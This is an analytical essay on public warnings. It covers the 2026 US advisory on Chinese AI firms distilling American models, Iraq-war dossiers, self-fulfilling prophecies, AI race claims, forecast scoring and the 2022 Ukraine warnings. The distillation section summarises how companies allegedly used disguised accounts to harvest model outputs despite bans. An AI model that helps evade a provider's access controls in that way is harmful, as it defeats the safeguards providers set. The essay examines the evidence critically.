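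SecureWorld's summary of the case against DeepSeek describes a campaign that fed the training of R1 and V3, and lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models the campaign targeted. All three came out after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, so they can have contributed only to later versions. The advisory also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. However, DeepSeek had said in its own report that the figure covered only the final training run and not earlier research.

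Later reporting gave the claim its best support, though only for one company. In November, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American developers' defences against distillation had partly held up Z.AI's next large model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, the model depended on distillation to some extent. But the report relies on an anonymous source, and Z.AI released another model that same week. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions, but even it concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a company gains from distillation.

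### What "likely with Chinese government awareness" means

"Likely" means 55 to 80 percent on the American scale, but the agencies may not have been using that scale, because a cybersecurity advisory is not a standard intelligence estimate. The phrase gives no confidence level. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that the phrase claims state awareness, not state direction. SecureWorld noted that the agencies offered awareness as an inference and presented no direct evidence of state direction.

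The word "awareness" also leaves out who knew, what they knew and when. Chinese officials certainly knew about distillation in general, because eight Chinese government bodies encouraged its industrial use in January 2026. They knew of the American accusations by April at the latest, when the Chinese embassy answered the White House memorandum, as WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reports. In July American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. It is uncertain whether any official knew, before 2026, that particular companies were using false accounts, and the agencies' sentence does not make clear that "likely" applies to this question.

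The evidence that the Chinese government directed companies to distil American models is weaker still. The government documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ended and organised collection began. Companies carrying out a government order would have less need to ask, although they might still do so to protect themselves if the policy changed.

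### How the accusation grew in the retelling

News reports and officials sometimes went further than the documents. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* changed the memorandum's "foreign entities, principally based in China" to "China-backed actors", which implies help from the state. CyberScoop turned the advisory's statement about the companies' strategy into one about "China's AI industrial policy", though it did tell readers that Beijing had not directed the practice.

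Calling distillation "theft" adds a legal claim to the factual ones. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that the word is wrong because a distiller never obtains the model's code or its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), only answers it would give any customer. Copyright and trade-secret law are therefore a poor fit for this conduct, but using false identities to get round a ban may break American law on computer fraud. "Used false accounts" is easier to prove than "stole", and it identifies the conduct that the companies could stop.

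The accusers also had an interest in how the public understood the accusation. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and argued in its disclosure that distillation strengthens the case for them. That is a reason to look harder at its claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, though not to doubt its count of accounts.

### The replies

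China's Foreign Ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded and said the country's progress came from self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry answered none of the allegations about particular companies. Moonshot replied more specifically, telling Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

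China's Commerce Ministry made a better argument when its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, distil each other's models, and that Washington was applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This argument has good support. Elon Musk testified in *Musk v. Altman* that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Lambert thinks training on other models' outputs is among the most useful everyday methods in the field.

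If distillation is normal, the Chinese companies are more likely to have done it, but their doing it is weaker evidence of a hostile plan. By arguing that it is normal, the ministry therefore concedes much of what it denies when it calls the accusations "groundless". It also doesn't address the false accounts, which are the strongest part of the American case. A fair warning would accuse the companies of using false accounts and give distillation as the reason they used them.

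*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any of the companies on its export blacklist over distillation. This is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because the government may have held back while Trump and Xi prepared for their November summit.

### How caveats disappeared before the Iraq war

In 2002 the British and American governments each published a paper on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that drew on secret assessments. A British committee under the former cabinet secretary Robin Butler and the US Senate's intelligence committee later compared the public and secret versions, and both reported in July 2004.

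| In the secret assessments | In public |
|---|---|
| British intelligence on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy" (March 2002) | Tony Blair told Parliament in September that it was "extensive, detailed and authoritative" |
| Chemical and biological munitions could be ready for firing within 20 to 45 minutes | Iraq could have some weapons of mass destruction ready within 45 minutes of an order |
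| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes | Iraq "has continued" its weapons programmes |
| "We have little specific information on Iraq's CW [chemical weapons] stockpile" | The paper left this out and kept an estimate of the stockpile's size |
| The US agencies had low confidence in judging when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons | The paper gave no confidence levels |

The last row concerns intention. American intelligence agencies were fairly sure, though wrong, about what weapons Saddam had, and said privately that they could not tell when he would use them. The public version of their assessment described the weapons but left out the doubt about his intentions.

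The 45-minute claim shows how omitting a brief explanation can mislead. British intelligence officers believed that the original report referred to battlefield munitions, such as shells, not long-range missiles. Neither the secret assessment nor the published dossier made this clear, and some newspapers reported that Iraq could hit British bases in Cyprus within 45 minutes. Butler's committee concluded that officials should not have included the claim without explaining what they thought it meant. It also said that the dossier had a serious weakness because it did not make clear the limits of the intelligence. It found no evidence that anyone had deliberately distorted the intelligence assessments themselves.

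The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. Deleting "we judge" presents an opinion as a fact, even if an editor does it only to improve the style. The public paper also said that Iraq could potentially deliver biological weapons against the American homeland, which the committee found inconsistent with the secret estimate.

According to the Senate committee, the intelligence did not support most of the main judgments even in the secret version, so better editing would not have fixed the estimate. The committee blamed this partly on "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on old ones and forgot how uncertain the old ones were. If an argument has three steps, each 80 percent likely when the earlier ones are true, the conclusion is only about 51 percent likely. An analyst who treats the first two steps as facts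 will report the conclusion as 80 percent likely.

An organisation can guard against such losses by giving the people who made the assessment a veto over the public text. It can also state the likelihood in the same sentence as the claim, so that a reporter who quotes it will include the likelihood unless they deliberately cut it.

### Rewriting the advisory

The main sentence of the distillation advisory stated as fact that Chinese companies were conducting "systematic extraction" of American models' capabilities through campaigns that "form the core" of their strategy. Another passage added the likely awareness of the Chinese government. The agencies may hold secret evidence that would justify stronger wording, but the public evidence supports something like this:

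> Staff at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax very likely (80 to 95 percent) used disguised accounts to collect American models' answers in bulk and train their own models on them. We have moderate confidence in this. Anthropic traced accounts to all three companies, and OpenAI separately reported similar activity linked to two of them, but no outsider has checked the logs. Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI likely (55 to 80 percent) did the same, though the evidence against them is thinner. We do not know how much any company's progress depended on this practice, and Moonshot says that its latest model improved for other reasons. Developers in many countries distil other companies' models, and our objection is to the false accounts. The Chinese government has known of these accusations since at least April 2026, and we think some officials likely (55 to 80 percent) knew of the practice before then.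 We have low confidence in that because we infer it from the government's close interest in these companies and have no direct evidence. We have no evidence that the government ordered the practice. We would raise our estimate of the state's role if we found an official order or public money for the accounts.

Reporters will shorten three paragraphs to one line, so the agencies should write that line themselves: "Staff at several Chinese AI companies very likely used false accounts to copy American models, and there is no public evidence that Beijing ordered it."

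## How a warning changes what it warns about

The actor named in a warning will usually read it, and both the actor and its rivals may then act differently. A warning that describes an intention correctly when it is published can therefore be wrong a month later because publishing it changed the actor's plans.

### How the accused and others respond

A warning deters an actor only if the actor decides that its plan will no longer work or will do it too much harm. For example, an army may have lost the advantage of surprise, or a developer may expect a visit from its regulator. The actor must also expect to be better off if it drops the plan. If a watchdog group will denounce the developer Larkmoor whatever it does, Larkmoor gains little by hiring an outside tester. Even an accurate warning can fail to deter. American officials correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the policy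 response was less urgent than the warning, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*.

Some actors postpone or hide a plan instead of dropping it. In December 1995 the United States detected preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The American ambassador showed Indian officials satellite photographs, the *New York Times* reported the preparations, and India did not test. In May 1998 a new Indian government did, and American intelligence agencies learned of the tests from its announcement. The Indian teams had worked largely at night and tried to keep the site looking normal. The 1995 warning may have delayed the tests by more than two years, but it also helped India hide the later preparations, because the American photographs had shown what satellites could see.

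A public warning can make its target more determined to act. In May 1938, reports of German troop movements led Czechoslovakia to call up some of its reserves, and Britain and France warned Germany not to attack. The reports were wrong, so the warnings had not stopped an attack, but when none came, foreign newspapers wrote that Hitler had backed down. A draft German directive dated 20 May stated that he did not intend to attack Czechoslovakia in the immediate future unless provoked. On 30 May he signed a new version declaring his unalterable decision to destroy the country by force, and the army had to be ready by 1 October. Hitler already wanted Czechoslovakia, so the humiliation probably hastened his plan more than it created it.

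Publishing evidence can also reveal how the issuer obtained it. In 1927 British ministers quoted decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, which then switched to ciphers that Britain could not break. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this problem the disclosure dilemma. In a 2019 article on nuclear weapons, they argued that governments often keep quiet about violations to protect their sources, and that they can share what they know more easily with an international body that can keep secrets. They found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. A regulator that accepts whistleblowers' documents in confidence could make it easier to share evidence about AI. But the public can't check that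 evidence, and whoever supplies it can choose what the regulator sees.

A warning can also give third parties a reason to arm. In a 2018 article, Carnegie and Carson argued that exposing one state's violation may convince others that the rules are failing, which makes them more likely to break the rules themselves. Proof that one developer had skipped its safety tests might similarly persuade rivals that they must skip theirs too. Third parties may also draw a conclusion the issuer did not want. In 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt portrayed relations with Japan as tense, hoping that Britain would restrain its Japanese ally. British officials decided instead that the United States needed restraining more than Japan did.

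How an actor responds to a warning depends largely on why it was making preparations. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis explained that a state looking for easy gains will back off when others show they are ready to resist, whereas a frightened state will see the same readiness as a threat and arm further. The issuer may not notice the difference. In *New Global Disclosure Release Analyzes Intelligence Failures* (2000), an extract from his 1979 report for the US Office of Naval Research, Stech argues that observers find it very difficult to see another state's hostile conduct as a reaction to their own state, and instead attribute it to the other state's character. An issuer whose warning has provoked the actor is therefore likely to take the response as proof that the warning was right.

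### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described an invented bank that was sound until a rumour that it was insolvent led its customers to rush to withdraw their savings, and it failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief come true. Another of his examples is two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, both stockpile weapons, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Whoever predicted the war then cites it as proof that they were right from the start.

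*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) examines when predictions are likely to fulfill themselves. To show that a particular warning did so, a critic needs evidence that people believed it, acted on it, and by their actions brought about what it predicted.

Merton noted in a footnote that a prediction can also change people's behaviour so that the predicted event does not occur, which he called a "suicidal prophecy". Most people who issue warnings hope for this, so accuracy is a poor measure of their success. Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, argued that anyone assessing warnings must consider the policy context in which people make and use them as well as their accuracy. Chan also cautioned that case studies written after the event contain important biases. For example, a scholar who studies only famous surprise attacks will miss warnings that prevented an attack.

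### The race claim as a cause of racing

The claim that China is racing to AGI could become self-fulfilling. The published evidence suggests that China's leaders have other priorities, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that they may feel compelled to race if the claim becomes widely believed.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the choice as a game between two countries, each of which decides whether to race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of the countries, but only their order matters.

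| Outcome | As advocates of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the advocates' numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing alone gains a country nothing, because a rival could steal or sabotage the leader's AI and hasty development could end in catastrophe. Even on their numbers, a country should race if its rival is certain to, since racing is then worth 1 and not racing is worth 0. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

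The argument depends mainly on how much more likely China is to race if the United States does. Suppose, taking the numbers literally, that there is a 90 percent chance that China will race if the United States does. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, racing is then worth 1.2 to the United States, and restraint is worth more only if it would reduce the chance of a Chinese race below 60 percent. On the advocates' numbers, restraint would have to reduce it below about 27 percent. A warning that China will race whatever happens implies that American restraint would achieve nothing. If Americans believe it, they will race, even if restraint would have worked.

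The missile gap is a partial precedent. The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, although it knew by late 1961 that it was ahead. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans in 1961. He added that the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later disputed this account of the arms race, so the case does not prove that fear of a gap caused the Soviet build-up.

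There is good evidence that American officials believed in an AI race and acted on that belief. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly out of fear that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

There is much less evidence that these policies have made China race. According to an American visitor, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who advocate safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, and it concerns the debate about safety, not a crash programme. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says the country will explore ways to develop general AI. That wording is too tentative to show that people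 who warned of a race in 2024 were right, or that their warnings caused one.

### The case for warning of a race anyway

People who think the race is real reply that playing it down would be more dangerous than warning about it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the reasoning behind this the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems can do most AI research, each improvement would speed up the next, and even a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. The leading country could then develop weapons that disable its rivals' defences, possibly including their nuclear forces, and shut down every other AI programme. If this is right, failing to warn of a real race could lead to permanent defeat, while a false alarm would waste money and damage relations that governments could later repair. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with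 a healthy lead could use some of that time to make its AI safe.

This is a good reason not to wait for certainty before warning. But a race could also do permanent harm. Rendall and colleagues fear it could provoke a war or cause humanity to lose control of AI. They also point out that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would care about safety once it was ahead.

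Chinese leaders, like American ones, can follow the argument that the first country to reach AGI will rule the others. The more firmly they believe it, the more threatening they will find an American declaration of a race. The assumption that makes missing a real race so harmful therefore also makes a false alarm more dangerous. An issuer who fears that China is racing could publish the indicators that would reveal this and report how many have appeared, without announcing that a race has begun.

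### Who promotes the claim and who gains

The table gives examples from Transformer's account of how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race.

| Who | How they used the idea of competition with China | What they wanted or stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | Told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
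| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | Told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | Military contracts, including one worth $249 million in 2022 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | Paid for a website warning that a California bill would let China take the lead | Defeat of a bill requiring safety tests |
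| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Warned that China could surpass the United States if it built powerful AI first | Export controls that also hamper competitors |
| Nvidia | Argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Fewer limits on its chip sales |

One official who dealt with OpenAI's 2017 claim later concluded that it was just a sales pitch, according to the *New Yorker*. Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite policies on chip exports, yet both appeal to the need to stay ahead. If companies can use the idea of a race to argue for either policy, a company's claim that there is a race is weak evidence about China.

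Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. But some people who make the claim probably believe it. Biden's advisers, for example, seem to have feared a Chinese lead for reasons of national security. Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, supported two of the research organisations that helped shape Biden's policy and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Transformer's article criticises ideas that its funder's money helped to spread, so this connection is little reason to doubt it.

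### The German atomic bomb

During the Second World War, fear of Germany's nuclear programme helped produce the first atomic bombs. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can be split, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. This private warning was reasonable, because the evidence showed that Germany might be able to build a bomb, and a government preparing for war had an obvious reason to want one.

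In 1942 the German authorities decided that an atomic bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and did not begin the huge industrial effort it would have needed. The Allies did not know this. By early 1944 British intelligence had largely concluded that there was no big German programme, but General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer evidence. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for it. In Strasbourg in November 1944, they seized the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

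The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left around the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that the bomb might be used against Japan. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japanese cities in August.

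Fear of a German bomb led the United States to create the weapon and gave other countries a reason to want one, though it was not self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, because it did not lead Germany to build a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on splitting uranium. He guessed that the work had become secret because the Americans intended to build a bomb, and he urged Stalin to start a Soviet programme.

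By the time of the Strasbourg discovery, the United States had a new reason to finish the bomb, which was to defeat Japan. A race to AGI could also outlast the fear that started it, because the companies in the race would still expect to profit from AGI even if they learned that China was not racing.

### When nothing happens

The Alsos team could read the other side's papers, but a group that warns about a company usually sees only the outcome. If Larkmoor holds its outside tests after all, the warning may have changed the company's plans, or the company may have intended to hold them all along.

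Suppose the watchdog group had put the chance that Larkmoor meant to skip the tests at 60 percent, and thinks a warning has a 50 percent chance of stopping a company that means to skip them. Of 100 companies in Larkmoor's position, 60 would mean to skip the tests, and the warning would stop 30 of them. The 40 that never meant to skip the tests would hold them anyway. So 70 companies would hold the tests, and 30 of those, or about 43 percent, would have meant to skip them. If Larkmoor holds the tests after the warning, the group should lower its estimate that the company originally meant to skip them from 60 to about 43 percent.

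The estimate would fall to zero if warnings never worked and stay at 60 percent if they always worked, because the company would then hold the tests whatever it had intended. A group that believes its warnings are very effective therefore learns almost nothing about intentions when the event it warned of doesn't happen, and it should be wary of claiming credit for preventing it.

The group's case is stronger if Larkmoor hired a tester at a premium the week after the warning than if the company can produce a contract signed months earlier. The group can also look at similar developers that nobody warned about and see how many held their tests. Sometimes only private records reveal the truth, as the German directives of May 1938 did.

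The group should also say whether its probability accounts for the warning's effect. In this example, the chance that Larkmoor will skip the tests is 60 percent if nobody warns about it and 30 percent if the group does. A group that publishes only the first figure will appear alarmist even if both figures are right.

### Scoring a set of warnings

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong, though a series of outcomes can. If a group issues ten warnings that each give an event a 20 percent chance, about two of the events should happen. Forecasters whose stated probabilities match the actual frequencies are well calibrated. Ten warnings are still very few to judge by. Even if 20 percent were correct every time and the events were independent, exactly two would happen in only about 30 percent of such sets, none in 11 percent, and four or more in 12 percent.

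The Brier score measures the size of the errors. For each warning, the scorer takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. The average of these squares is the score, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If two of the ten events happen, the group's score is

(2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16

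| Forecasts for the same ten cases | Brier score if two events happen |
|---|---|
| 20% for every case | 0.16 |
| 0% for every case | 0.20 |
| 50% for every case | 0.25 |
| 90% for every case | 0.65 |
| 60% for the two that happen, 10% for the rest | 0.04 |

The group in the first row is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its audience which of the ten actors to watch. The forecaster in the last row can, and scores much better despite being a little too cautious about every case.

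Successful warnings distort these scores. If ten warnings at 20 percent stop half of the planned acts, only one event follows and the Brier score improves to 0.10, although the group now appears to have exaggerated. If ten warnings at 60 percent also stop half of the planned acts, the number of events falls from six to three and the score worsens from 0.24 to 0.30. A group that wanted only a good score would therefore have a reason to hope that its more confident warnings failed.

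David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated, and good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. The main error was underconfidence. Analysts hedged more than their accuracy justified, especially on difficult forecasts and those that mattered most for policy. Because the error was systematic, Mandel and Barnes could greatly reduce it by adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

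The study shows that careful analysts can forecast political events well, but it covered only one country's service, and the forecasts were in secret reports. Public warnings are harder to score because the people concerned can read and respond to them. A watchdog group that issues three a year will also need decades to collect enough for a reliable adjustment.

A record of each issuer's scores would still help the audience tell which issuers deserve more attention. Stech notes that intelligence agencies worry most about failing to warn and leaders worry most about false alarms, so leaders receive many warnings and dismiss them as hedging.

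### Scoring the steps before the act

A group can collect results faster by scoring the claims on which its warning depends, such as preparations it says the actor has made or orders it says managers have given. It should write down each claim and its probability before publishing. Claims about the past or present work best, because the warning cannot change them. A year later, the results for Larkmoor might look like this.

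| Claim about the situation on the day of publication | Probability | Finding | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor had reserved chips for a run starting in March | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| It had no contract with another outside tester | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| It had told its engineers that outside tests were optional | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| A senior manager had ordered the run to start without outside tests | 60% | Unknown | Not scored |

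The average for the three claims the group could check is about 0.14. If Larkmoor then held the tests, the group could still show that its account of the preparations was mostly right. It could also see that it had been wrong about what the engineers knew, and ask whether the contractor who made that claim was reliable.

A serious weakness of this method is that an issuer can be right about every preparation and wrong about the intention. The claim in the last row of the table comes closest to showing what Larkmoor intended, but it is also the one outsiders are least likely to be able to check. Orders usually become public through leaks or lawsuits, which are more common when something has gone wrong, so scores based on orders may make issuers look more accurate than they are.

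Counting preparations can also mislead an issuer about timing. According to CIA's *Strategic Warning*, signs may thin out just before an attack. A group that had predicted a steady increase in preparations would then score badly just before the attack it had correctly predicted. An actor can also hide its preparations, as India did before its 1998 nuclear tests, or stage them to embarrass its critics.

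A group that issues warnings will be tempted to raise its average score by including easy claims, such as a prediction that Larkmoor will continue to buy chips. Someone outside the group should therefore choose which claims count, including at least one that would probably be false if the actor's intentions were innocent.

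## Revising, correcting and withdrawing a warning

An issuer revises a warning when new evidence changes its estimate, corrects one that contained a mistake when issued, and withdraws one it no longer stands by. In early 2022 the White House both corrected and revised its warnings about Ukraine, and listeners could not always tell which it was doing.

### The warnings about Ukraine

In October 2021 White House officials saw troop movements and other intelligence suggesting that Vladimir Putin might attack Ukraine, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). By early November, 90,000 Russian troops were near the border. President Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to tell the Russian leadership what Washington knew. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) compares his trip with earlier private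 missions to Moscow. In December officials went public, giving the *Washington Post* an estimate that the force could reach 175,000. The Harper's essay *Operation Overshare* (2022) complained that reporters had received "on a platter" the kind of document they normally spend years trying to obtain.

| Date | What American officials said in public | Known change in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia is planning an offensive that could begin early in 2022 | The build-up, and intelligence on Russian plans |
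| 18 January 2022 | Russia could attack "at any point" | Russian troops had begun to arrive in Belarus, north of Kyiv |
| 25 January | An invasion "remains imminent" | No sign that Putin had decided |
| 2 February | The White House no longer calls an invasion imminent | None, only the wording changed |
| 11 February | An invasion could begin any day if Putin orders it | More forces in position, but no order |
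| 18 February | Biden is convinced that Putin has decided | Intelligence that Russian officers had received an order to proceed |

On 18 January 2022, White House press secretary Jen Psaki said that her warning of a Russian attack on Ukraine was starker than earlier ones (AFP, *U.S. Believes Russia Could Attack Ukraine 'At Any Point'*, 2022). The next day, Biden predicted that Putin would "move in" to Ukraine but admitted that nobody knew Putin's intentions (Liptak, *White House says Russian invasion of Ukraine remains 'imminent'*). When a reporter asked on 25 January how the risk had changed, Psaki said an invasion remained imminent, then added that she could not predict Putin's decision (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, January 25, 2022*, 2022).

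Her two statements are consistent only if "imminent" meant that Russia was ready to attack at short notice. Most listeners would have taken it to mean that an attack was about to happen. A senior intelligence official later told The Intercept (2022) that the CIA had reported throughout January that Putin was preparing to attack but had not decided to do so. The public warning was therefore stronger than the private assessment.

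On 2 February Psaki said the White House had stopped using "imminent" because it implied that officials knew Putin had decided, according to The Hill's *White House says it's nixing use of 'imminent' to describe Russian invasion*. She was right to explain the correction, but the word she preferred, "could", is the kind of reassuring wording that Grabo objected to. On the same day the Pentagon announced that 3,000 troops would go to Germany, Poland and Romania. Psaki said that no particular event had prompted the deployment (Liptak 2022, *White House says it's no longer calling potential Russian invasion of Ukraine*). Anyone trying to judge whether the danger had grown therefore heard softer language and saw a tougher response, although the evidence had not changed.

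On 11 February Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told Americans in Ukraine to leave within 48 hours. According to the White House transcript of his briefing, he said that an invasion could begin any day "should Vladimir Putin decide to order it", but that the United States did not know whether he had. PBS NewsHour had just reported, citing three officials, that Washington believed Putin had made up his mind. Sullivan denied it and made clear which piece of evidence was missing by saying that the intelligence did not include a definitive order to proceed.

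He was less clear about how likely an attack was. He called it "a very distinct possibility" and said it was hard to give percentages, so listeners had to guess, as Kent's readers had in 1951. When reporters asked what had changed in the past day or two, he pointed to the positions of Russian forces and declined to discuss intelligence.

A reporter also mentioned Iraq and asked for the underlying evidence. Sullivan replied that the Iraq claims had been about intentions and hidden things, whereas anyone could see the Russian troops. He was right that the troops were visible, but the main claim about Iraq concerned hidden weapons, which are a capability, and Putin's intention in 2022 was as well hidden as Saddam Hussein's had been. Sullivan's better argument was that American predictions of a build-up in November, December and January had come true, which listeners could check.

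The assessment changed a week later. On 15 February Biden still called an attack "very much a possibility" in White House remarks, but on 18 February he said he was convinced that Putin had decided. The White House's *Remarks by President Biden Providing an Update on Russia and Ukraine* (2022) records that when a reporter asked why, he answered only that the United States had "a significant intelligence capability". According to NBC10 Boston's *US Intel Shows Russian Military Officials Given Order to Proceed With Invasion*, a US official and another person said that very recent intelligence showed Russian officers had received an order to go ahead. Sullivan had said this evidence was missing, but the public learned of it from anonymous sources instead of the president.

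Biden may have kept quiet about the new evidence to protect its source, but he could have said that it concerned orders and not troop numbers. He did say that Russia could still choose diplomacy, so a cancelled invasion would not have proved him wrong.

The dates in warnings of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were often wrong. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, note that officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January and Biden told allies it could come on 16 February. On 15 February, as Moscow announced that some troops were returning to base, a Russian spokeswoman declared that Western war propaganda had failed. Britain's chief of defence intelligence answered that he had seen no evidence of a withdrawal, according to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*. The invasion began on 24 February. Putin may have postponed it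 or the officials may have misjudged the date, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows which.

### Objections from Kyiv, Paris and Berlin

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, objected to the American warnings because he doubted Russia would launch a full invasion and thought talk of one was already hurting his country. In January he told Biden to "calm down the messaging" because it was causing panic in the markets. Gustafson and colleagues cite estimates that put the economic cost at over $15 billion. Zelensky later said that chaos before the invasion would have made people flee and left Ukraine easy to conquer.

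The White House defended its candour on 31 January, PBS (2022) reported, and stopped using the word "imminent" two days later. Biden changed his position, but Zelensky did not. At a conference in Munich on 19 February, the day after Biden's statement, Zelensky said that Ukrainians did not need to panic, according to AFP's *White House reaffirms Russia could attack Ukraine 'at any time'* (2022).

Zelensky was wrong about the likelihood of an invasion but had a point about the harm the warnings did. Washington issued them, but Ukraine bore the harm when they frightened investors, much as Americans sheltering from tornadoes bear the burden of the Weather Service's false alarms. But playing down the danger also did harm. Ukraine's top general, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster, and political barriers held him back. Most Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas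 region, although Sullivan had named a rapid assault on Kyiv as a possibility and Britain had published a map of likely routes. The warnings did not persuade the planners to defend the north adequately, and Russia began the war with twelve times as many forces there as Ukraine.

French military intelligence saw the same troops. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that his analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They expected Russia at least to wait for better weather. Gustafson and colleagues describe this as mirror imaging, the assumption that an adversary weighs costs as you do. Intelligence from allies persuaded the French only on the evening before the attack.

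In late January the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, said that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. The White House held the same view, so Berlin and Washington disagreed less about the evidence than about how to act on it. Kahl later reportedly told Burns that the invasion would not happen, and he was in Kyiv when it began. In 2023 he said that American and British intelligence had been a little more courageous than his own, and had got the date right after earlier getting it wrong.

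Dylan and Maguire ask why a bluffing government would move field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition on such a scale. French and German analysts could have decided in December which of these movements would change their minds. They might still have kept their view, but they would have had to explain why.

### What the disclosures did and did not achieve

The disclosures did not prevent the war. Gustafson and colleagues write that they could never have deterred Putin, and Dan Lomas, one of the three, had made the same argument in the RUSI article published when the invasion began. The evidence can't establish that, because nobody knows what Putin would have done if Washington had kept quiet. The disclosures may have led him to delay the attack or drop part of his plan. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College, describes their aim as deterring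 the campaign or at least disrupting it.

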